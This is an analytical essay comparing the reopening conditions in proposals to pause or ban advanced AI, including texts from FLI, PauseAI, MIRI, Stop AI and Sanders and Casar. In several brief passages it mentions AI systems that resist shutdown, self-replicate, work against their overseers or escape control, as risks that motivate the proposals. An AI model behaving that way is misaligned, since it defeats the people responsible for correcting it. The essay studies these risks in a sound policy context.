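# Reopening Conditions in AI Pause Proposals: What They Reveal and When a Pause Becomes a Ban

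## What is a reopening condition, and what could it reveal?

Proposals to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ in what they require before development may start again. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has made two such proposals that would end in different ways. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement gave no duration, but called for the prohibition to be "not lifted before" there was both broad consensus among scientists that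 developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

The 2025 wording contains a *reopening condition*, the clause in a halt that sets out what must be true before the halted activity may resume. This clause gets little attention in the debate about halting AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) attributes the neglect to early work having focused on the restrictions themselves, and adds that some people see the lack of consensus about how an agreement should end as a barrier to reaching one. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which loosens the limit, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. In Finke's model, states cap the computing power used to train an AI system and can raise the cap in steps. Because development can resume gradually, both kinds of condition count as reopening conditions.

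Readers tend to infer from a reopening condition what its writers believe. Someone who wants development to stop until scientists agree on a method seems to think that a method might exist, while someone who wants it stopped permanently seems to think otherwise. These inferences may be unsound, and they fail if the reader confuses kinds of halt that are only superficially similar.

### Pauses, prohibitions and bans

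A *pause* is a halt that its proposers mean to end, either on a set date or when an attainable condition holds. FLI's 2023 letter called for a fairly narrow pause. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

A *conditional prohibition* has no end date but would end if a stated condition were met. FLI's 2025 statement belongs in this category, although its phrase "not lifted before" introduces only necessary conditions. On a strict reading, consensus and buy-in must both exist before anyone lifts the prohibition, but nobody has to lift it once they do. The natural reading is that the two together would be enough, but the institute did not write that.

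A *permanent prohibition* is a ban with no stated conditions for lifting it. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas combined a permanent prohibition and a pause in one bill in September 2026. According to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses "permanently ban" for the first measure and "temporarily pause" for the second.

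"Permanent" here means that the proposal's text includes no way to end the restrictions. They could still be undone later. Congress can repeal a statute, and Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if all of them consent.

A *de facto ban* is a halt that is worded as temporary but has no realistic prospect of ending. Nobody can identify one from the text alone, because it depends on whether the reopening condition can be met, which is a matter of science and politics. Critics are still quick to make the accusation. After the blogger thezvi defended FLI's 2025 statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a reader asked in the comments whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the statement's two conditions. The reader thought the clause looked like an excuse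 to stop AI "more or less forever".

A conditional prohibition whose condition is never met has the same effect on a laboratory that wants to build superintelligence as a permanent one. But people who write a reopening condition can be held to it, which is a concession that those who write none have not made.

### Three diagnoses

People can agree that advanced AI is dangerous and that somebody should stop it, yet still disagree about the obstacles to building AI that is powerful, controllable and aligned. *Alignment* means making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

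The *impossibility diagnosis* is that nobody can ever build such AI. On this view, a system far more capable than its overseers will always be able to act in ways they can neither predict nor bound, so more research postpones the failure without preventing it. Some defenders rely on theorems about the limits of computation. OpenAI comes close to this view in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it writes that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. But OpenAI says only "may", and it goes on to propose limits that can change as confidence in safety techniques increases, which it would have no reason to do if it held the impossibility diagnosis.

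The *unsolved-science diagnosis* is that such AI may be possible but nobody yet knows how to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) follows this reasoning when it argues that governments should set conservative limits early, rather than risk overshooting, because researchers lack reliable methods for predicting when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. The word "premature" in the title fits this diagnosis because it implies that there might be a right time to create superintelligence.

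The *competence diagnosis* is that the obstacle lies with the developers and the institutions around them, because they are rushed, have the wrong incentives, lack skill or lack oversight. A laboratory that fears its competitors will skip precautions it knows how to take. FLI reasoned this way in 2023 when it described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" and complained that the technology was not getting the planning and management it deserves.

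One way to tell the diagnoses apart is to imagine giving the whole job to the best possible institution, with no rivals and unlimited time. The competence objection would mostly disappear immediately. A person who thinks the science is unsolved would still object at first, but might stop thirty years later, when the institution published its results. A person who thinks safe superintelligence is impossible would object both before and after the results were published.

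The competence and unsolved-science diagnoses are compatible, and people often state them together. In its sentence about the race, FLI also complains that not even the creators of these systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. In his office's release, Sanders says both that company leaders do not fully understand the technology and that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not have the future in their hands. The impossibility diagnosis is harder to combine with the others. Someone who holds it can also think the companies are reckless, but cannot think that more careful companies would solve the problem.

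Another objection fits none of these categories. Even if a laboratory had a superintelligent system and could show it was safe, a person might still say that a private company has no right to make a decision of that size for everybody else. This objection is about *legitimacy*, so engineering cannot resolve it. FLI's demand for public buy-in is most easily read this way, and so is its 2023 complaint about leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

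### From the clause to the diagnosis

The thesis under test is that the subject of a reopening condition points to the diagnosis behind it. People who write a condition name a change after which they would withdraw their demand, so their worry must be one that this change would remove. A person worried only about reckless companies has no reason to ask for a theorem about neural networks, because a theorem would not restrain those companies. Similarly, an audit regime cannot supply a scientific method that nobody has discovered. A person who believes that no change would help has no reason to write a condition at all.

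That gives the following matches.

| What the authors require before reopening | What it suggests they are worried about | An example of such a clause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing would suffice: they state no condition | Impossibility | Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence |
| A technical result, or scientists' agreement that there is one | Unsolved science | The scientific consensus in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement |
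| Audits, licences or a treaty | Competence | Sanders and Casar's pause until a regulator has set rules |
| Public consent | Legitimacy, which is none of the three diagnoses | The public buy-in in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement |

The examples illustrate kinds of clause. They do not establish what Sanders, Casar or anyone at FLI believes. If the thesis were true, it would justify inferring their beliefs from the clauses.

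Probabilities make the claim more exact. Let *C* be a kind of clause, *D* a diagnosis and *D′* a rival diagnosis, and let P(*C* | *D*) be the probability that someone who holds *D* would write or sign a clause of kind *C*. Seeing *C* favours *D* over *D′* to the extent that the ratio P(*C* | *D*) / P(*C* | *D′*) exceeds 1. If people who think safe superintelligence is impossible sign conditional prohibitions about as often as people who think the science is unsolved, the ratio is near 1 and an outsider can't tell from the clause which view a signatory holds. The thesis is that the ratios for the matches in the table are comfortably above 1, though they need not be enormous. It would fail if authors mostly chose their conditions for other reasons, such as what a coalition would sign or a legislature could pass.

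### The parts of a clause

A workable reopening condition specifies four things: what is halted, what standard of evidence must be met to reopen, who judges whether it has been met, and what happens if nobody acts. A proposal may define some of these precisely and omit others. The phrase "until it is safe" leaves almost all of them open.

Proposals that all speak of "pausing AI" would halt quite different things. FLI's 2023 letter covered training runs above a benchmark that already existed. Its 2025 statement covers a kind of system that did not exist when the institute wrote it, so thezvi read it as not calling for an immediate pause, and argued that those who thought superintelligence was years away should expect little effect on development until then. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, read the same statement and could not see how existing research would proceed under an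 "until proven safe" rule. The definition of superintelligence also affects what is halted. Sanders and Casar's summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the bill's threshold as exceeding human cognitive ability. A system exactly as capable as people would fall under the permanent ban on the first wording, but might fall only under the pause on the second.

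The *standard of evidence* is how much proof reopening requires, and of what kind. In 2023 FLI wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from the criminal courts, and in 2025 it wanted consensus. OpenAI proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They might do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Finke identifies a trade-off between a condition's accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether the risk has really fallen, and its verifiability, meaning how easily everyone can tell when it holds. A calendar date is extremely easy to verify but has almost no connection with the risk. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to absorb AI is much closer to what people care about, but Finke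 rates it lower on verifiability.

The *judge* is the person or body with authority to declare that the condition holds. FLI named no judge in its 2025 statement. OpenAI doesn't name one either, though it concedes that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Under Finke's proposal, states would set up a new organisation to propose the conditions, and the states themselves would have to agree to them.

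The *default* is what happens if nobody acts, and it may matter more than the wording of the condition. A call for a pause with an end date lapses on that date, as FLI recognised in September 2023 when it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition stays in force if nobody acts. Finke's recommended treaty runs for five years, after which states that still cannot agree on conditions may extend it by two years or let it expire. The same disagreement among experts would therefore end a pause with a fixed date but prolong the prohibition in the 2025 statement.

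The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, is unusually explicit about each part. It would halt the construction or upgrading of AI data centres, which supply computing power for research and training, but not research or training themselves. The standard for lifting the halt is that Congress has enacted one or more laws ensuring, among other things, that the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release. Congress is also the judge, because one of those laws must expressly terminate the moratorium. The halt would therefore stay in place if Congress did nothing, or if it met every other requirement without expressly ending the moratorium.

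Sanders quotes both FLI texts in the bill's findings, but his conditions don't closely resemble those in either one. In the table, federal review before release belongs with audits and licences, and letting affected communities approve or reject a data centre belongs with public consent. He also requires that new data centres create union jobs and not raise consumers' electricity bills, but the table has no row for those conditions.

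## When do the main AI proposals say development could resume?

Sanders could write a checklist of laws into his data centre moratorium because Congress, which would impose the halt, could also pass those laws. The campaigners and researchers behind most other proposals have no such power, and they describe the end of a halt more loosely. Some give a length of time, but more often they describe something that people would have to know or agree on before development resumed.

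### Lengths of time

FLI's 2023 letter asked for a pause of "at least 6 months" but did not set out what should happen if the laboratories still weren't ready after that. It also said that powerful AI should wait until we are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", but gave no date for this. A laboratory that stopped for six months and then trained a larger model without this confidence would have complied with the request but violated the principle behind it.

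The confidence condition would be harder to meet for each more powerful system, because FLI wanted the confidence to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". The condition also requires positive effects, which involve more than safety. FLI worried about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, so a perfectly obedient system that put most people out of work might still fail.

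In its FAQs, FLI conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its more immediate hope was that companies would stop racing and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It also said that a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up. Two years later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Both six-month figures concern how quickly rivals could catch up, not how long it would take to make AI safe.

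Others have asked for very different periods. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for "an extra year or two" in an essay of September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI, in its plan *A Narrow Path*, wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for about 20 years. A fixed period is easy to verify, as Finke noted of calendar dates. But readers can't tell from its length alone what the proposer expects to have changed by the end.

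### Scientific consensus, and one changed word

FLI's 2025 statement gives no number, and paraphrases have changed its condition. On the day of the launch, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban "until that technology can be deployed safely". FLI's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable". Taken literally, these are strange conditions for a ban on development, because nobody can deploy a system, or show that it is reliable, if nobody may build it. The statement itself avoids this problem because its condition is about what scientists expect. They must broadly agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably".

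Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, told FLI that it was just a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On his reading, development would halt as a side effect, because nobody can meet the requirement yet.

The word "will" broadens the requirement, so it can be about competence as well as unsolved science. Whether people will do something safely depends on who does it and who supervises them, as well as on whether a safe method exists. A scientist might accept that a sound method existed and still refuse to join the consensus because the most likely builder was a company in a hurry.

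The Future of Life Institute's later statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), supports a prohibition "until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably", again with strong public buy-in. If the test is whether it *can* be done safely, the scientist in the example has no reason to withhold agreement, because the method exists whoever ends up using it. The declaration also replaces "not lifted before" with "until", which makes it more natural to read the two conditions as sufficient for lifting the prohibition.

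The two versions would let development resume in different circumstances, so a legislator who copied the sentence into a bill would have to choose one. The difference may not have been intended, since whoever edited the sentence may just have been tidying it. The declaration's signatories also agree only with "the spirit of" its principles, so the exact wording may matter less to them.

The declaration also includes a restriction with no reopening condition. Under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", FLI rules out AI systems designed so that they can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If scientists came to agree that superintelligence could be built safely, but only by letting a system improve itself, the prohibition on superintelligence could end. The rule against self-improvement would still block the only known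 safe method.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, proposes a wider halt in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Its subtitle refers to closing "the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at about human level across cognitive tasks. The MIRI researchers cite the essay among proposals to "prevent the creation of ASI before we are ready", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. If they have read him correctly, he too allows that people might one day be ready.

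### PauseAI's "temporary" pause

PauseAI, a protest and campaign group with members in more than 15 countries, wants to stop the training of systems much closer to those that already exist. PauseAI (2024) proposed pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. The revised version, PauseAI (2025), called for a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems" until the same conditions are met. The group's index of pages still uses the newer wording.

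The technical definitions changed less than the headline. Both versions cover any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) or uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training. FLOP are floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications, and their total roughly measures how much computing went into a model. A third test originally covered any model that its developers expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. It now covers any model likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Systems already on sale exceed that score, so this pause would restrict developers immediately, unlike a prohibition on superintelligence.

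The 2025 revision added the word "temporary" but kept a passage on what to do if the pause cannot end. PauseAI wrote that the alignment problem "may be unsolvable", and that in this case "we should never allow training of such systems". The group has thus committed in advance to what should follow if safe AI proves impossible, without claiming that it is. FLI has not made such a commitment in either its letter or its statement.

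This commitment has less practical effect than it seems to. Thirty years of failed alignment research would look much the same whether the problem was unsolvable or just very hard, and the pause would continue in both cases. Only something like a proof of impossibility would distinguish the two. Still, the passage warns supporters that the pause they are marching for might never end.

PauseAI is less clear about how much safety it wants. In the headline, people must "know how" to build the systems safely, but in the list of treaty measures, governments should allow training only if safety "can be guaranteed". These are different standards. Engineers know how to build safe bridges, but few would guarantee that a particular bridge will never fall. If PauseAI means "guaranteed" strictly, its condition is much harder to meet than FLI's, because scientists could reach a broad consensus without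 a guarantee.

PauseAI requires more than a solution to the technical problem. It says even safe, controllable AI should be built only under "strong democratic control", because a superintelligence would be too powerful for a single company or country to control. It also wants an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size. Development would therefore resume one approved run at a time, with no general reopening.

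In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI members da Rui and Fournes recently gave a version of the condition that leaves more room for a permanent halt. They write that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to keep them safe and under control. They call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. So PauseAI might stop demanding a pause because it had found a better policy, a reason its formal proposal does not mention.

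### MIRI's agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written the most detailed account of how a long halt might end. Its draft agreement, published in November 2025, is meant to show what the prohibition in FLI's statement "could look like in practice", so its list of conditions can be read as an attempt to spell out FLI's much shorter one.

#### What would stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in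 a monitored facility.

These limits are low. PauseAI's threshold for computing power is ten times MIRI's ceiling. The team estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developer could not lawfully train it again from scratch. People could keep using existing models, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement mentions possible exceptions for specialised training, such as for narrow safety or medical purposes.

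A ceiling on computing power would not hold AI capabilities still by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing. The team cites a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for *n* years, a training run at the ceiling would achieve what now takes

3^*n* × 10^24 FLOP.

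After five years the multiplier is 243, so the largest lawful training run would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. After twenty years it is about 3.5 billion. Twenty years is too long to trust the trend, but the calculation shows why a halt that might last decades can't rely on a fixed ceiling. The proposal would also restrict research into better AI algorithms and let officials revise the thresholds as the technology changes. Officials might have to lower the ceiling long before anyone considered raising it.

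#### How long it would last

The team expects to postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades", a phrase kept in the 2026 conference version of the paper. This long timeline is mainly a precaution, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. The team thinks governments should prepare for a long halt and end it early if the problem turns out to be easier. It says a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

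The team considers it an irresponsible gamble to rely on AI to speed up alignment research. If AI systems can do this research, a few years of their labour might replace decades of human effort. The team concedes that this approach "might work" if AI companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are now. But early human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to create. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or people would have to get useful research out of systems that were working against them.

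Much of the disagreement about how long a pause should last is over how far AI that is too weak to be dangerous could advance alignment research. Someone who expects such AI to solve most of the problem has little reason to plan for a pause of decades. The MIRI team argues that nobody should be confident it would be enough, which leaves open that it could help.

#### What might end it

The agreement is meant to last until the conditions surrounding AI development are "no longer catastrophically dangerous". The team then suggests what this might involve, while leaving the details "open to debate". It names four conditions:

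- a strong field of alignment research with a "years-long track record" of solving such problems
- an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods"
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution"

The track record and the consensus are separate conditions, though both concern unsolved science. A track record consists of problems that researchers have already solved, presumably on systems weaker than superintelligence. The consensus would be about whether the methods will work on superintelligence, which nobody will have built. A good track record wouldn't guarantee that consensus. The team itself expects much tougher alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. Scientists might therefore remain divided over whether the methods would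 carry over, and the consensus condition would then keep development paused.

Misuse controls and a monitored project are matters for governments, and they fit the competence diagnosis. The project also changes what "resuming" means. If governments adopted this condition, a project under worldwide supervision would develop superintelligence, and the companies that had stopped would not go back to racing each other.

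The team nevertheless gives the science priority. It rejects licensing as a substitute for a halt because "nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values, including regulators", and it expects that problem to remain even if institutions improve quickly. Once researchers had found a way to align advanced AI, the team would still want it built by someone more careful than today's competing companies.

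World leaders might add further requirements. The team mentions unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical instability and misuse, and expects leaders to want years or longer to deal with these problems even if alignment proves easy. A government that insisted on solving mass unemployment first could keep the halt in place long after the technical danger had passed.

#### Conditions outside the treaty text

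The four conditions come from the team's explanation of the agreement and do not appear in MIRI's May 2026 summary of the agreement's fifteen articles. The articles instead give procedures for changing the rules. Technical officials could update most definitions, including the training thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Fundamental changes would need both countries' consent, and a review conference would meet every three years. As summarised, these procedures would let the two governments reopen development or keep it closed whether or not the four conditions were met.

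A country could not resume development just by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could take steps to ensure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. But the team admits that the agreement might fail. If leaders came to suspect a secret project elsewhere, they might consider "nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves". The halt would then end because governments feared losing a race, possibly without any progress on the alignment problem.

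An earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has even less detail on reopening. It accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It specifies "unlimited duration" and no conditions for resuming, though according to a note, treaties of unlimited duration "do not necessarily last forever". The drafters left out conditions deliberately. They considered a treaty that would also commit countries to a shared vision of how AI development could eventually continue, but thought agreeing on that vision would be "an extra difficult step". Countries could agree to stop the race first and negotiate how to continue separately.

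The book warns about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", which leaves open that other techniques might work. The drafters left out a reopening condition because they thought it would make the treaty harder to agree. A missing condition therefore may not mean that a proposal treats safe superintelligence as impossible.

### Bans without an ending

Stop AI, a civil resistance group, calls on governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI", which it equates with AGI. Its reasons include human extinction and mass job loss. If extinction were the only worry, a ban could end once somebody showed that the AI was safe. But a safe and very capable system could still take people's jobs, so someone who objects to AGI mainly because of jobs can support a permanent ban without holding any view on whether alignment is possible.

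Sanders also called for an outright ban on superintelligence when he announced his bill with Casar on 3 September, and was the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator was ready, but development could then resume only as far as the permanent ban on superintelligence allowed.

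That limit applies whether or not a system is safe. Besides systems that match or exceed human performance, Sanders and Casar would ban any with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The MIRI team similarly defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Both definitions depend only on a system's capabilities, so they cover one that could overthrow a government but reliably never would. The MIRI team expects governments to lift the restrictions if alignment succeeds. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, the ban would remain even then unless Congress amended the law.

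### The terms side by side

A blank cell in the table means that the proposal contains no term for resuming development on that subject, though its authors may still have a view on it.

| Proposal | What would stop, and for how long | Impossibility | Unsolved science | Competence | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | | Safety protocols; confidence that risks are manageable | Audits by outside experts | Confidence that effects will be positive |
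| FLI, 2025 statement | Superintelligence, with no end date | | Scientific consensus | On one reading, consensus that it "will" be done safely | Public buy-in |
| FLI, 2026 declaration | Superintelligence, with no end date | | Consensus that it "can" be done safely | | Public buy-in |
| PauseAI, 2025 version | Training of the most powerful general AI, "temporarily" | Never resume if alignment is unsolvable | Knowledge of how to build it safely | An agency's approval of training runs | Democratic control |
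| *An International Agreement* | Training above 10^24 FLOP and some research, for potentially decades | | Track record in alignment; consensus on methods | Misuse controls; a globally monitored project | Possibly unemployment and concentration of power |
| *A Draft of a Treaty* | Superintelligence and work towards it, for an unlimited duration | | | | |
| Stop AI | Smarter-than-human AI, permanently | | | | |
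| Sanders and Casar, ban | Superintelligence, permanently | | | | |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Advanced AI, until a regulator is ready | | | Federal rules and model reviews | |

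## Does the clause show what its authors believe?

None of the proposals compared so far is openly based on the claim that safe superintelligence is impossible. PauseAI only allows that it might be, and advocates of permanent bans give several reasons for wanting them. If a reopening clause shows what its authors believe, people who do argue from impossibility should ask for a permanent ban, so their proposals are a useful first test.

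### What impossibility advocates ask for

The closest fit is an argument that Remmelt Ellen promotes. Ellen coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field. His online profile links to an explanation of why AGI "could not be controlled enough to stay safe". The argument comes from Forrest Landry, whom Ellen calls his mentor.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* gives a short version of the argument. An AGI would consist of many interacting components, and no built-in mechanism could detect and correct most of their effects on the environment. Effects that helped the components survive or replicate would reinforce themselves. Over time, conditions on the planet would shift to suit the artificial components and become unlivable for humans. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* adds a physical reason to expect that the components and humans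 would need different conditions. Hardware is made of hard materials such as silicon, which are chemically inert at the temperatures people live in, whereas human bodies depend on organic molecules that react continuously.

If this argument is sound, neither careful companies nor further research could change what the components need to exist. A permanent ban follows naturally. Stop AI, whose blockade of OpenAI the post defends, demands such a ban, so the clause matches the diagnosis.

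It's harder to infer Stop AI's beliefs from its demand for a permanent ban, because its fear of mass job loss could also lead it to make that demand. Another reason in its proposal is that human thought should always remain at the forefront, a belief that could stand even if every step of the argument about components were refuted.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is probably the best-known academic who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, and he doesn't fit the thesis. In UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), he said he did not think it was possible "to indefinitely control superintelligence". Yet in the same answer he asked only for a conditional prohibition, under which nobody would build it until a company or scientist could prove that a safety mechanism would work at any level of intelligence.

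He was more explicit when Lex Fridman asked whether he wanted to pause AI for six months or completely. He answered that the condition should be "not time, but capabilities" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). If he was right that nobody could achieve those capabilities, the pause "becomes a permanent ban". If Fridman was right, developers could go ahead as soon as they had them. Yampolskiy took the same position in Seoul in 2026, saying that people should not build superintelligence until they know how to control it, and that this would effectively mean a ban (Viet Nam News, *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks*, 2026). He had also signed FLI's 2023 letter.

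One reason he might write a condition that he expects nobody to satisfy is that he loses nothing by it. If control is impossible, "until" has the same effect as "never", and people who disagree with him about the science can still support "until". He also thinks developers should bear the burden of proof, as makers of cars and medicines do, and the condition places it on them.

He also seems to mean it. When UofL News asked him for the best-case scenario, he answered "I'm wrong!", and on his Future of Life Institute profile page, *Roman Yampolskiy*, he writes that a superintelligence aligned with human values "would be the greatest invention ever made". That view gives him a reason to let development resume if someone meets the condition, however confident he is that nobody ever will.

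Yampolskiy's diagnosis does show in what his condition requires, though. When Fridman asked him to name the capabilities he would require, Yampolskiy said he wanted people to be able to explain everything about a system's design and workings, predict its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, control it, verify it and communicate with it unambiguously. A couple of minutes later he said that nobody could completely explain a sufficiently large system, because no human can comprehend trillions of connections. So he thinks at least one of his requirements can't be met for the systems in question.

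He also told Fridman that safety must be "a hundred percent indefinitely". thezvi would also have people wait until the danger has fallen, and doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, but he would accept a risk that was "very low. Not zero", since never building it has serious downsides too. Both men say "until", but they require different standards of evidence, and a reader who only checked whether a condition existed would miss that difference.

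### Clauses written for an audience

People also choose conditions with other people's reactions in mind. In October 2025, Dean Ball criticised FLI's new statement and got into an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed it. As thezvi quotes him, Ball objected to the reopening condition itself. He wrote that if the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever", "I would have remained silent." He was concerned about the "until proven safe" issue, though that wording was his own gloss and FLI had asked for consensus, not proof.

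Kokotajlo was surprised. He imagined the writers had included the condition as "a sort of conciliatory/compromise/nuance clause" to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball. "I guess they were wrong," he added.

This was a guess about what other people intended, not testimony. thezvi also expected most readers to see the clause as conciliatory, and he doubted that Ball would have kept quiet about a "never". But if the guess is right, it weakens the thesis, because someone who wants the widest possible coalition has a reason to write "until" whatever they believe about alignment. The wording would then be better evidence of whom the writer hoped to reach than of what the writer believes.

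Ball's preference is more reasonable than it sounds. He seems to have been willing to accept a flat "never" as a moral declaration, and he partly accepted a comparison with calls to abolish slavery. An "until" clause, unlike a flat "never", needs someone to examine the evidence and rule on it. Ball had already argued that stopping superintelligence would take global coordination, which thezvi understood to mean a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". If that is the worry, the "until" clause is the more alarming of the two.

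The statement's wording may also be loose on purpose. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, one of the people behind the statement explains that detailed questions about laws and safety standards can wait until there is the political will for a ban. They compare this to laws against child pornography, where experts and legislators settled who counted as a child after most people had agreed that a law was needed. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, made much the same point to Ball about child labour. This is a reasonable way to campaign, but it means that readers who compare "will be done safely" with "can be done safely" may be finding a distinction that nobody intended.

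A fixed end date also may not show how hard its supporters think alignment is. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers reasoned that people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down enough for the world to get ready. Nine months earlier, Kokotajlo had backed a prohibition with no end date. He need not have changed his mind about how hard alignment is, because the reported reason concerns how much delay people could achieve, not whether anyone could ever build superintelligence safely.

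Sometimes the clause doesn't fit the argument next to it. The subtitle of the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* predicts that AI "will become inscrutable and uncontrollable", then calls for development to stop "until we have a necessary safety conversation". If the prediction is true, it is hard to see what the conversation could achieve, apart from persuading everyone to stop for good. Editors often write subtitles, so the mismatch may not be the author's, but the public usually sees an advocate's demand at about this length.

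### One text and many signatories

Signatories have even less control over the wording than writers do, because they can only choose whether to sign. The 2025 statement had 32,214 signatories when thezvi wrote his post. He says that Nate Soares of MIRI would have written a different statement but signed this one to avoid quarrelling over small differences, and that he felt the same. The Future of Life Institute wrote that not all signatories of its 2023 letter "agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK".

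The signatories' comments on the 2025 statement, most of them in Hardin's press release, show how widely their views can differ. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said that to advance safely towards superintelligence, scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". This is almost purely the unsolved-science diagnosis, and Bengio evidently thinks a solution exists.

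The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the same sentence, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power "that we could neither understand nor control". Taken literally, that is the impossibility diagnosis. No discovery can change what is true by definition, so the scientific consensus that Fry signed up to wait for could only come about by mistake. But he may not have meant it so strictly, and a line in a press release is weak evidence of what anyone thinks about the limits of control.

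Other signatories had worries that a technical solution would not remove:

- Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, said that nobody knows how to control such machines, but also that creating them would be immoral and "completely unnecessary".
- The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" too.
- Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another actor, mostly objected to what technology companies would do with it, such as grooming children and selling advertisements.

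Moore and Harari could accept that the scientists had reached a consensus and still see no point in going ahead. Gordon-Levitt's complaint is closest to the competence diagnosis, and he might feel differently about another developer.

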